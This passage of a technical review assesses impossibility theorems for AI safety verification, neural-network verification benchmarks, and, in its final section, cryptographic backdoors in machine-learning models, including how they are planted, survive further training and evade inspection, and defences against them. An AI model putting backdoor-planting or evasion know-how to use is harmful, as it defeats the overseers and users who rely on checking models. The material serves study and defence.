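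The proof starts from a safe network and changes its weights in the direction that reduces its margin. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change can always push the margin below the required level. This is true only if the margin starts exactly at that level. If it starts higher, a small enough change leaves it above that level because, as Yao notes in the proof, the margin varies continuously with the weights.

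The two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is a counterexample. On the unit square its output never exceeds 1, so it meets a limit of 1.5 with a margin of 0.5. Its nine parameters are four weights and two constants in the units, and two weights and one constant in the output. If each parameter changes by at most 0.05, each unit's output rises by at most 0.15, because both inputs are at most 1, and the two units together give at most 1.3. The output weights multiply this by at most 1.05 and the output constant adds at most 0.05, so the output is at most 1.415. Every network whose parameters lie in this nine-dimensional cube of side 0.1 is therefore safe, and the cube has positive volume. Yao's definition of robust safety also allows small changes to the input, and these networks still satisfy it for inputs up to 0.03 outside the square.

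Yao's own experiment also suggests that the safe set does not have measure zero. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below 1 percent. A random sample would almost surely contain no member of a measure-zero set, yet Yao presents the low share as support for the theorem. The experiment tested only for a low failure rate, however, which is a weaker requirement than robust safety. Two further theorems, that training paths never reach the safe set and that no finite dataset can guarantee safety, assume that the set has measure zero, so they give no independent support.

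Safe networks may well be rare among all possible networks. So are networks that can recognise a cat, and training finds those routinely.

### Queries and weights

Agarwal pairs her trilemma with a second argument, which she calls the statistical barrier. A tractable verifier can make only polynomially many queries, so it observes the model's answers on a finite set of inputs. Some other model gives the same answers on all of these inputs but misbehaves elsewhere. A sound verifier must reject the bad model, and because it can't distinguish the two, it must also reject the good one.

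This is right for a black-box verifier, which can only query the model. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the model itself, and a white-box verifier can read the weights. In her running example, each model has one parameter θ and outputs 1 if its input x, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. A model counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same output for every input outside the interval between these numbers, so a black-box verifier that tests only such inputs cannot tell them apart. A white-box verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05.

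Even a black-box verifier needs only one query here. At x = 0.05, the model outputs 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, which settles every case except θ = 0.05 itself. Agarwal proves that any verifier with n queries must wrongly reject aligned models over a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, but her proof sets the limit for θ after the verifier has chosen its queries. In practice, the limit is part of the specification, so the verifier has it from the start.

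Agarwal maintains that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP, but it would not remain for white-box verifiers, because a fast, sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks would then exist. A proof of the barrier for white-box verifiers would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. Verifying an infinite set of inputs also does not require infinitely many checks, since the proof for the two-unit network covered every point of a square with two cases.

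Agarwal also tested the trilemma on a small trained network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, which was meant to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square. A method that tracks the range of possible values through each layer certified this for boxes covering up to 49 percent of the square, but for the whole square it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002. She takes this as the gap that her theorem predicts. However, the 32 hidden units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, so a complete verifier could settle the question by solving at most 529 linear programs. The experiment shows how loose one method is on a network that other methods can handle easily.

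### Rice's theorem and finite machines

Undecidability is a stronger obstacle than NP-hardness because no amount of computing time overcomes it. Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the argument with a gatekeeper that must approve programs written by an AI assistant. One program simulates a given computation and "opens the safe", a forbidden action, if the computation ever stops. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this in every case. Another program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and opens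 the safe if it finds one, so the gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture to certify it. Watching a program will eventually expose any violation, but no set of rules with checkable evidence can clear every safe program.

These proofs apply only to programs that can run for unlimited time with unlimited memory. A language model with a fixed context window and fixed numerical precision has neither, so its safety on all prompts is decidable, at least by trying every prompt. Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem does not cover such models and relies on NP-hardness instead.

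Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also grants that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe. He argues that this is not enough, because a guarantee should hold for every finite hardware configuration, and a 1950 theorem by Trakhtenbrot makes that general question undecidable. But a company that deploys one model on known hardware does not need a guarantee that covers all finite machines.

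Agents come closer to meeting the conditions of Rice's theorem. An agent that calls a model repeatedly, saves notes to files and runs its own code can carry information far beyond one context window. With unlimited storage, it could simulate any program. Real storage is limited, so a closed system with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it hasn't misbehaved after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will never misbehave. Whether it will ever misbehave is therefore decidable, but with one gigabyte of storage, the check could take 2 to the power of eight billion steps.

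Time limits help more. If a program may run for only T steps, the gatekeeper can run it in a sandbox for T steps and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that any method that is much faster in the worst case must sometimes abstain or make mistakes. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper's method on its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, so any prediction made before the time limit is wrong.

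For an agent with an ordinary time limit, T steps of computation are feasible, since running the agent once takes about as many. But the result covers only a single run with a known input, and an agent that reads web pages could receive any of a vast number of inputs. Pérez-Acle also tested the idea on 2.2 million random programs and found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs don't represent AI agents well, but the finding is consistent with the proof, which relies on a program built to defeat its own checker.

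### Unprovable truths about prompts

In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop a model from producing forbidden content. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in which Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. NIST concluded that there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

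*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses a version of Gödel's theorem, published by Gregory Chaitin in 1974, about statements of the form "no program of at most n bits prints the string x". If a proof system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first one that proves such a statement for a given n, and print the string x it concerns. The program would consist of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, it would therefore be shorter than n bits and still print x, contradicting the proved statement.

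Vassilev applies this to the set of forbidden prompts. For some forbidden prompts, the guardrails cannot prove that no short program prints them. But a filter only needs to recognise that a prompt is forbidden, and the theorem does not show that it will fail to do so. For example, a filter that accepts only 100 approved questions blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies and some truths about their complexity are unprovable, but no forbidden prompt gets through.

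Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems with finite context windows. Its proof allows for the case where short programs can print every forbidden prompt. In that case, the statement about complexity is false, so a sound checker's inability to prove it does not show a gap in the guardrails.

NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating guardrails frequently and preparing to recover quickly. This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is practical. Vassilev cites attacks on language-model agents that succeeded almost every time.

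Hasan (2026) makes a related argument in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an input, an output and a policy as one string and proves that no fixed proof system can prove "this instance complies with the policy and has complexity above n" once n passes some threshold. He then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances of high complexity. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the claim about complexity is unprovable by itself, even when compliance is easy to prove. Suppose the policy limits a car to 30 kilometres per hour. A noisy camera image can give the instance high complexity, but checking compliance still takes one comparison of two numbers. Whenever a computer can check compliance with a policy, the computation itself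 serves as the proof. Hasan himself recommends attaching a proof to each output.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, had already warned that some impossibility theorems are too specific or contain implicit assumptions that limit their application. They still concluded that theorems of the deductive type rule out 100 percent guarantees of security.

### Deciding all models and proving one

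Even if every theorem in these papers were sound, the final step would have a gap. It becomes visible when the two claims are written out:

- Hardness: there is no polynomial-time algorithm that gives the correct verdict for every network f.
- Assurance: for the network f that a developer wants to deploy, someone has a sound proof that f is safe.

The two-unit network belongs to a class for which verification is coNP-complete, yet its safety proof takes two lines. Complexity theory does not define hardness for a single network and a single specification, because the answer is either yes or no, and one of two trivial programs prints it. Such a program is not evidence of safety, but it shows that "verification is NP-hard" describes a family of problems rather than any single member. Similarly, Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides every program, but engineers still prove things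 about particular programs.

A developer can therefore give up completeness. A sound verifier that often returns "don't know" will fail to certify some safe models, but every certificate it issues is valid. Pérez-Acle makes a similar point about his gatekeeper, which needs a checkable list of programs rather than a way to classify every program. The list must include every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse, and it may include or omit any other harmless program.

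Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results may have little bearing on practice, and replies that highly capable systems are powerful optimisers that seek out edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This reply conflates two kinds of worst case. Seeking out edge cases means looking for the worst input to a given model, which is why a safety claim should cover all inputs. The hardness theorems are about the worst model for a given verifier, and finding a model's worst input does not make that model harder to verify. The two coincide only if someone designs the model to resist verification, as Yao does in a separate theorem with a cryptographic backdoor.

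The gap in the argument means that a frontier model may have a short safety proof, but it doesn't provide that proof or guarantee that one exists. If NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks have no short proof, and a given frontier model could be one of them.

### The next model

The pessimists' best reply is that developers release new models every few months and adjust them in between, and every change to the weights can invalidate the old proof. A proof that took years of work on one model would be obsolete before anyone could use it. Developers therefore need a method that works reliably on each new model in reasonable time, which begins to resemble the sound, complete and tractable verifier that the trilemma excludes.

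Gumbau Mezquita extends this argument furthest, to AI systems that rewrite themselves. He treats self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next, and assumes that the rule can make at least one safe program unsafe. He proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will preserve its safety status. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

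The theorem applies Rice's theorem, and its conclusion again moves from a claim about all programs to a claim about each one. Suppose that "safe" means answering every input with a positive whole number, and that the first version always answers 1. The update rule adds 1 to every answer that equals the program's answer to input 0, and deletes all other answers. This rule makes many safe programs unsafe, so it meets the theorem's assumptions. But starting from the first version, it produces a second that always answers 2, a third that always answers 3, and so on. A one-line induction proves that all these versions are safe, even though they all behave differently.

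A developer can also choose an update rule under which the system adopts a new version only if it comes with a proof of its safety, and otherwise keeps the old one. Gumbau Mezquita recognises that the system then has to wait for the verifier. In a competitive industry, that delay may be a serious disadvantage.

The reply about new models still has force after these corrections, but it now concerns the networks that developers will actually train rather than all networks. A single proof is not enough for that class either. But the method doesn't have to succeed every time, because a developer can discard a model that the verifier cannot certify and train another. A verifier that certifies one candidate in ten would be enough for a developer who can afford to train ten, though frontier models are so expensive to train that there may be almost no such developers. The hardness theorems don't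 establish how often training produces networks that are hard to verify, so they leave open whether the success rate would be one in ten, nearly 100% or practically zero.

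## Are trained networks as hard to verify as the worst case?

The hardness proofs use networks built to encode logical formulas and graphs. Networks trained on data may be much easier to verify. Other problems have proved easier in practice than in the worst case. Engineers successfully use SAT solvers to check chip designs, although the problem these programs solve is NP-complete. The simplex method solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions. In 1972, Klee and Minty constructed distorted n-dimensional cubes on which it visits all 2ⁿ corners, but it usually finishes in a modest number of steps on the linear programs that businesses solve.

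These precedents have limits, so it matters why the practical cases are easy. SAT solvers still struggle with some fairly small formulas. For example, they may be unable to prove that a random formula with a thousand variables and about 4.3 clauses per variable has no solution.

In 2004, Spielman and Teng explained the simplex method's speed in practice using what they called smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the worst possible instance, random noise of size σ slightly changes every number in it, and the running time is averaged over the noise. They proved that for a version of the simplex method, this average grows only polynomially with the size of the linear program and with 1/σ. The slow cubes depend on exact coincidences between numbers, which real data rarely contain.

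The same could be true of neural networks. In the cut network, every weight is exactly −1, 0 or 1, and a single edge can decide whether the specification holds. A little noise in thousands of weights could easily change the output more than a single edge does.

### Noise does not remove the hardness

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that adding small random noise to a network's parameters is not enough to make exact verification easy. The theorem takes a network whose parameters lie between −1 and 1 and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and constant. It then rounds the results to a finite number of binary digits and limits them to the range from −2 to 2.

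The proof again starts from 3-SAT and uses four ReLUs for each clause. Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ be the values of the clause's three terms, where a term is x or 1 − x for some input x. Three units compute ReLU(ℓ − ½), one for each term, and enter the output with weight 2/3. The fourth computes ReLU((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − 1/3) and enters with weight −1. If k ≥ 1 of the terms are true, the first three units add k/3 and the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3, which leaves 1/3. If no term is true, all four units give 0. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the network's maximum is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

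If the two possible answers differed by only one clause, noise could hide the difference. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas where at most 90 percent can. For m clauses, the network's maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. A limit of 19m/60 is m/60 away from both.

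The noise affects up to 14m + 4 parameters, and its combined effect on the output also grows in proportion to m. On average, this effect is at most about 0.009m, while m/60 is about 0.017m. A sum of many independent terms is rarely far from its average, so the verdict stays correct with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). For m = 64 clauses, the smallest number the proof allows, the chance of a changed verdict is at most about 0.03 percent.

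Suppose a sound and complete verifier had a polynomial average running time on the noisy versions of every network. One could then determine whether a formula has a solution by translating it into a network, adding the noise and running the verifier with a time limit. This would put NP inside BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Complexity theorists consider that about as unlikely as P = NP. Soltanalian notes that combining the cut network with a similar gap theorem for largest cuts gives the same kind of result.

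In the paper's simulations of networks built from 1 to 128 copies of a small formula, the amount of noise the proof's bound allowed depended on the gap. It stayed near 0.0011 when the gap grew with the network but fell to 0.0000085 when the gap stayed fixed.

The theorem still starts from the worst network that an adversary can choose. A trained network is not a slightly noisy copy of a logical formula, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The theorem also leaves open fast verification for networks with few inputs, special architectures or margins created by training. But it does rule out the explanation that worked for the simplex method, which was that practical cases lack the coincidences that make the worst cases hard. If trained networks are easy to verify, it is because of some structure that they have beyond the absence of such coincidences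 in their weights.

### What branch and bound spends its time on

Most evidence about trained networks comes from branch and bound. This method first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each unit's weighted sum z over the whole input set. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and passes z along unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it is always off. Either way, it is linear on this input set and adds no error. Only units with l < 0 < u are undecided.

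For each undecided unit, the tool bounds ReLU(z) between two straight lines. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which for l = −1 and u = 1 is the bound (z + 1)/2 that was enough to verify the two-unit network. The lower line is λz, with a slope λ between 0 and 1. The tool works backwards from the output, combining these lines into a single linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the network's output. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute, and if it is at least zero, the proof is finished. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes to make this minimum as large as possible.

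When the bound is too loose and no counterexample turns up, the tool picks an undecided unit and splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. The unit is linear in each case, and the added constraint tightens the bounds on other units, which decides some of them without a split. The tool then repeats the process on each case. It can compute bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

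With k undecided units there are at most 2ᵏ cases, however many other units the network has. The width of the ranges also matters. For a range from l to u, the upper line is off by at most −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1 but only 0.05 for a range from −0.1 to 0.1. Shrinking the input set therefore helps by leaving fewer units undecided and reducing the error of those that remain.

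The same function can be easy or hard to verify, depending on how the network computes it. If z always lies between 0 and 2, then ReLU(z) equals z, and the unit is decided. But z also equals 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z), which replaces one decided unit with two undecided ones. ReluSplitter uses similar rewrites to make existing networks harder to verify, a mild form of deliberately planted hardness. The 2026 verification competition included 120 problems made from original and rewritten networks. A minimal tool that computes bounds without splitting into cases solved 52, and α,β-CROWN solved all 120.

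### What the competition tools can verify

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight participating teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later, Ladner and colleagues counted 11 teams with 13 tools. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers had Anthropic's Claude write over two months, came second with 3,108.

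The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Translated random 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
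| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, most of them in under 30 seconds and three in about 18 minutes each. Each property requires that the label stay the same when certain pixels of one picture change, from a single pixel up to all of them. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. Transformers multiply varying quantities together, and linear bounds are looser on such products than on a ReLU.

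Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, in about a second each. This would be a breakthrough if the proofs held up. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this problem set, removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, and warns that the set may therefore not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets.

Whether a network was constructed artificially or trained on real data does not determine whether today's tools can verify it. The networks in the 3-SAT row come from a hardness proof, and four tools solved all of them. Even worst-case constructions can be manageable when they have at most 100 variables. The traffic-sign networks came from ordinary training on photographs, and no tool proved any of their properties.

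The 94 percent is not an estimate of how often verification works on trained networks in general. The people who propose problems choose networks that the tools can load and properties that might be settled within the time limit, which makes the set easier than a representative one. Several of them also make it harder by removing whatever a simple method can prove.

A less selective test used six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. It reached no verdict on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5 percent. In one pair of networks trained to tolerate small changes to the image, the wider network timed out on 14.3 percent of images and the narrower one on 6.6 percent. In a pair trained to tolerate changes four times as large, both networks timed out on 1.3 percent.

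### Splitting the work across GPUs

Memory is a more immediate obstacle to verifying larger networks. Standard tools keep the network's weights and the coefficients of all the linear bounds on a single GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, June 2026) adapts two techniques from training large models to spread this load over two GPUs.

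One technique splits both the weights and the bound computations across GPUs. For a network with a single very wide hidden layer, it reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, however, it has to use cruder bounds for some intermediate layers. For a network with six layers of 256 units, the final bounds were still sound, but they loosened by more than 700, which makes them useless for most proofs.

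The other technique divides only the storage of the weights and fetches each layer when the computation needs it. The bounds stay identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent for wide networks. It saved no memory once branch and bound started splitting the problem into cases. A network with 1.5 megabytes of weights then needed about 1.5 gigabytes for the adjustable slopes, because the tool stores a separate set for every case it is working on. For proofs that need many cases, the number of cases may therefore be a bigger problem than the size of the model.

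### How far away is a language model?

Developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16 and 14 million times as large as the competition's vision transformers.

Verification work on language models has so far covered only parts of the models or tiny sets of inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the simpler networks that researchers use as readable stand-ins for its internal computations. They proved bounds on how far a stand-in can deviate from the original when synonyms replace words in a sentence. But they had to construct a new input set at each layer because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

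*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all of GPT-2's 124 million parameters but certifies a much weaker property. The predicted next token (a word or word fragment) must stay the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change by at most 0.002. The method certified 20 of 50 examples. These certificates fall short of proofs because the method doubles an estimated error as a safety factor, and the evidence that doubling is enough comes from random tests and attacks.

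The input space seems to be the largest gap. A vocabulary of 10⁵ tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that verification is practical only for input sets with structure that a proof can use.

A large number of inputs does not by itself make verification hard. The transformer problems in the competition allow each of 3,072 colour values to change by up to one step (1/255) in either direction. That gives up to 10¹⁴⁶⁶ different pictures, yet α,β-CROWN often covered them all in a few seconds, because the pictures are nearly identical and the network treats them nearly alike. The set of all prompts can also be described very briefly, but it is much more varied and includes legal questions, computer code and poems in Hindi.

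On such a set, almost no unit is always on or always off, since such a unit would contribute little to the model. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 hidden units each and applies them to every token. For a 1,000-token prompt, the proof would have to bound about 37 million unit values, in addition to the attention layers.

The property to be verified also differs. Most competition problems involve checking whether, after a single run of the network, one label keeps the highest score or a number stays within a range. A language model runs hundreds of times to produce an answer, with each token feeding into the next run, and no list of linear inequalities separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

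### Hardness or present tools?

Part of this gap clearly comes from the tools. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, checking some properties took days, and other checks never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The networks and properties were the same, so the early timeouts were not evidence that the problems lacked short proofs. The same may be true of the 77 transformer problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved.

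Other properties remain unproved because they are false, and a better verifier would only find the failures faster. Of the 1,080 properties of the sentence classifiers, 662 had counterexamples, even though those networks had been trained to be robust. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21 percent of cases.

Neither point helps much with a claim about all prompts. Branch and bound works well when a few splits decide most of the remaining units, and there is little reason to expect that with tens of millions of undecided units. However, this is a limit of one method. A better bound made splitting unnecessary in the two-unit network, and a language model might have regularities that allow a proof to treat huge numbers of prompts alike. The competition results don't show whether it does, because they concern small neighbourhoods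 of single inputs, where trained networks are often far easier to verify than the worst case. To learn more, researchers would have to train networks of increasing size on the same task and measure how the number of cases grows as the input set widens.

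## Can hard-to-verify behaviour be planted on purpose?

Trained networks may be easier to verify than the networks in hardness proofs, but someone with a reason to make a network hard to verify could do so using cryptography, which creates problems that are easy to solve with a secret key and infeasible without it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on its own records, but it has no such simple check for a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, say to the last digits of the requested amount. The company could keep the key to this backdoor and sell approvals.

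A backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the defender can see.

### What the attacker controls and what the defender sees

In the black-box version, the attacker can modify the finished model freely and the defender can only query it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the attacker can then plant an undetectable backdoor in any model if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A defender who also reads the weights may notice the signature check, which isn't hidden, but still cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor. Seeing inputs that others have used to trigger it doesn't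 help the defender find new ones.

In the white-box version, the defender sees the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The attacker has to run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and can tamper only with the random numbers. The theorem covers two simple types of network with one hidden layer, in which the hidden weights are random and training sets only the output weights. For cosine units, the tampering is undetectable if it is hard to find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For ReLU units, it is undetectable if the planted clique problem is hard. That problem is to find a group of points, all connected to one another, that someone has hidden in a random graph.

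The change that triggers the backdoor can be very small. Ordinary networks also have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause wrong answers. For inputs with d coordinates, the size of that alteration is about √d according to the general theory, while the backdoor needs a change of only about d^ε for some small ε. With a million coordinates and ε = 0.1, the two sizes are about 1,000 and 4, ignoring constants.

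Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. Nobody has shown that this backdoor would survive training all the layers of a network, as developers usually do. The backdoor is also easy to copy. The same change works on every input, so anyone with one triggered input and its original can work out the key. Their paper leaves open whether a backdoor can be both undetectable in the white-box sense and impossible to copy.

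### Giving up completeness no longer helps

A developer can work around ordinary hardness theorems by using a verifier that is sound but often returns "don't know", and training new models until one passes. White-box undetectability blocks this workaround too.

If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in a training algorithm, a fast, sound verifier can certify almost none of the networks that honest training produces, even if most of them are robust. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network, because every input to such a network has an adversarial example nearby. If the verifier certified even one honest network in ten, the difference in pass rates would reveal the backdoor, contradicting the assumption that it is undetectable. The same argument applies to robustness around a single photograph, as long as the allowed changes are large enough to include the trigger.

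The honest networks may still have short proofs of robustness. The argument shows only that no efficient method can find them from the weights, the data and the random numbers. It also doesn't apply to every training algorithm, and the two that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed are far simpler than language model training.

### Does a trap survive alignment training?

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a buyer who trains a backdoored model a little further can fail completely to remove the backdoor. Anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method, whatever the training goal. The new network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor already persist under gradient descent without this conversion.

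Yao makes the much broader claim that a cryptographic trap can survive any alignment step that preserves the model's capability. In the proof sketch, a policy applies a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and acts catastrophically whenever the first output bit is 1. According to Yao, no efficient alignment step can remove the trap without breaking the cryptography, and checking the resulting policy takes exponential effort.

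But this trap goes off on about half of all inputs. Twenty random tests would miss it with a probability of about one in a million, so no cryptanalysis is needed to show that the original policy is unsafe. Removing the trap doesn't require the key either. Yao's policy labels each action as catastrophic or safe, so a filter could replace every catastrophic action with a safe one. Yao's definition of capability may exclude such a filter, because it measures capability by circuit size and the filtered policy is a much simpler function. If so, removing the trap is impossible by definition, and the theorem has little bearing on real alignment methods.

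A trap with a rare trigger would be harder to expose by testing. But the claim about every alignment step would still need a separate proof, and for some tasks there are methods that provably remove any backdoor while keeping the model accurate.

### The developer is not the defender

The theorems concern someone who receives a network from a party they don't trust. A developer who trains its own model knows where the random numbers came from. In the white-box construction, this is an honest trainer's only advantage over an outside inspector, and it is enough to rule out this attack.

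A developer could also pass this assurance on to others. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it sampled them correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. The trainer would also have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, which takes considerably more computation than the training. The approach works only if the client can specify the algorithm, which a client buying expertise as well as computing power usually can't do.

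Such a proof can show that nobody tampered with the training, but a model can be unsafe without any tampering. A developer that builds on somebody else's weights is still in the defender's position for those weights, and a regulator who has only the finished network is in the same position.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops a defence that Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper, had earlier compared to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The defence is based on a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs.

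Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. The three calls involve random inputs, so the chance that any of them fails is at most about 45 percent. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program gets x + y itself wrong.

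The 2024 paper proves similar results for machine-learning models. If the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, a user can query the model at random points, fit a line through the results and use it to compute the answer at the input of interest. An attacker who corrupted the model near that input gains nothing, because the queries are almost always elsewhere. The method needs no access to the weights and no new training data. Versions also exist for polynomials and for simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees.

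The guarantee needs no security assumption about the model, whose average accuracy a defender can test, but it depends on an assumption about the true answers. It can also require a very accurate model. If each input has n values, the basic linear method guarantees an error on every input of at most 20n times the error allowed on most inputs. For pictures with 3,072 colour values, the model would have to be accurate to within 0.0000016 on most pictures to guarantee 0.1 on all of them. An improved version loses less accuracy if the noise in the true answers is harmless. For a language model, the bigger problem is that nobody knows of a comparably simple function that describes good answers to prompts.

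Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, needs weaker assumptions about the task. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can neutralise triggers much smaller than the noise. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one.

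### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

A defender can also wait for a suspicious input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. The attacker receives a random input as the trigger and must change the model's answer on it while changing at most a fraction ε of the model's answers overall. The defender then sees either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must tell which pair it is. The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could make the original and altered models look alike.

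With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. If that number is 1,000, an attacker can flip the answer on one of those points and get a model that looks as ordinary as the original. But if ε is far below 1/1,000, the defender can train several new models on random samples of the suspect model's answers. Most of the new models won't contain the alteration, so their majority vote on the trigger will differ from the suspect model's answer.

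This defence is fast whenever the class is efficiently learnable from examples. There is an even faster one for decision trees with random yes-or-no inputs. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of ending up 30 or more steps deep. If the altered tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2⁶⁰, the trigger's depths in the two trees must add up to at least 60. Its depth in the original tree is almost certainly less than 30, so its depth in the altered tree must be more than 30. The defender can therefore flag every input that ends up more than 30 steps deep.

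Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence does noticeably better than guessing for general circuits of polynomial size. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so no efficient defence works for all neural networks. An efficient defence could still work for the networks that training produces.

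### Could ordinary training do this by accident?

The best evidence comes from work on poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of training examples. The attacker can install a trigger rule only if training learns it from those examples, so they can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and recover any rule the attacker did install.

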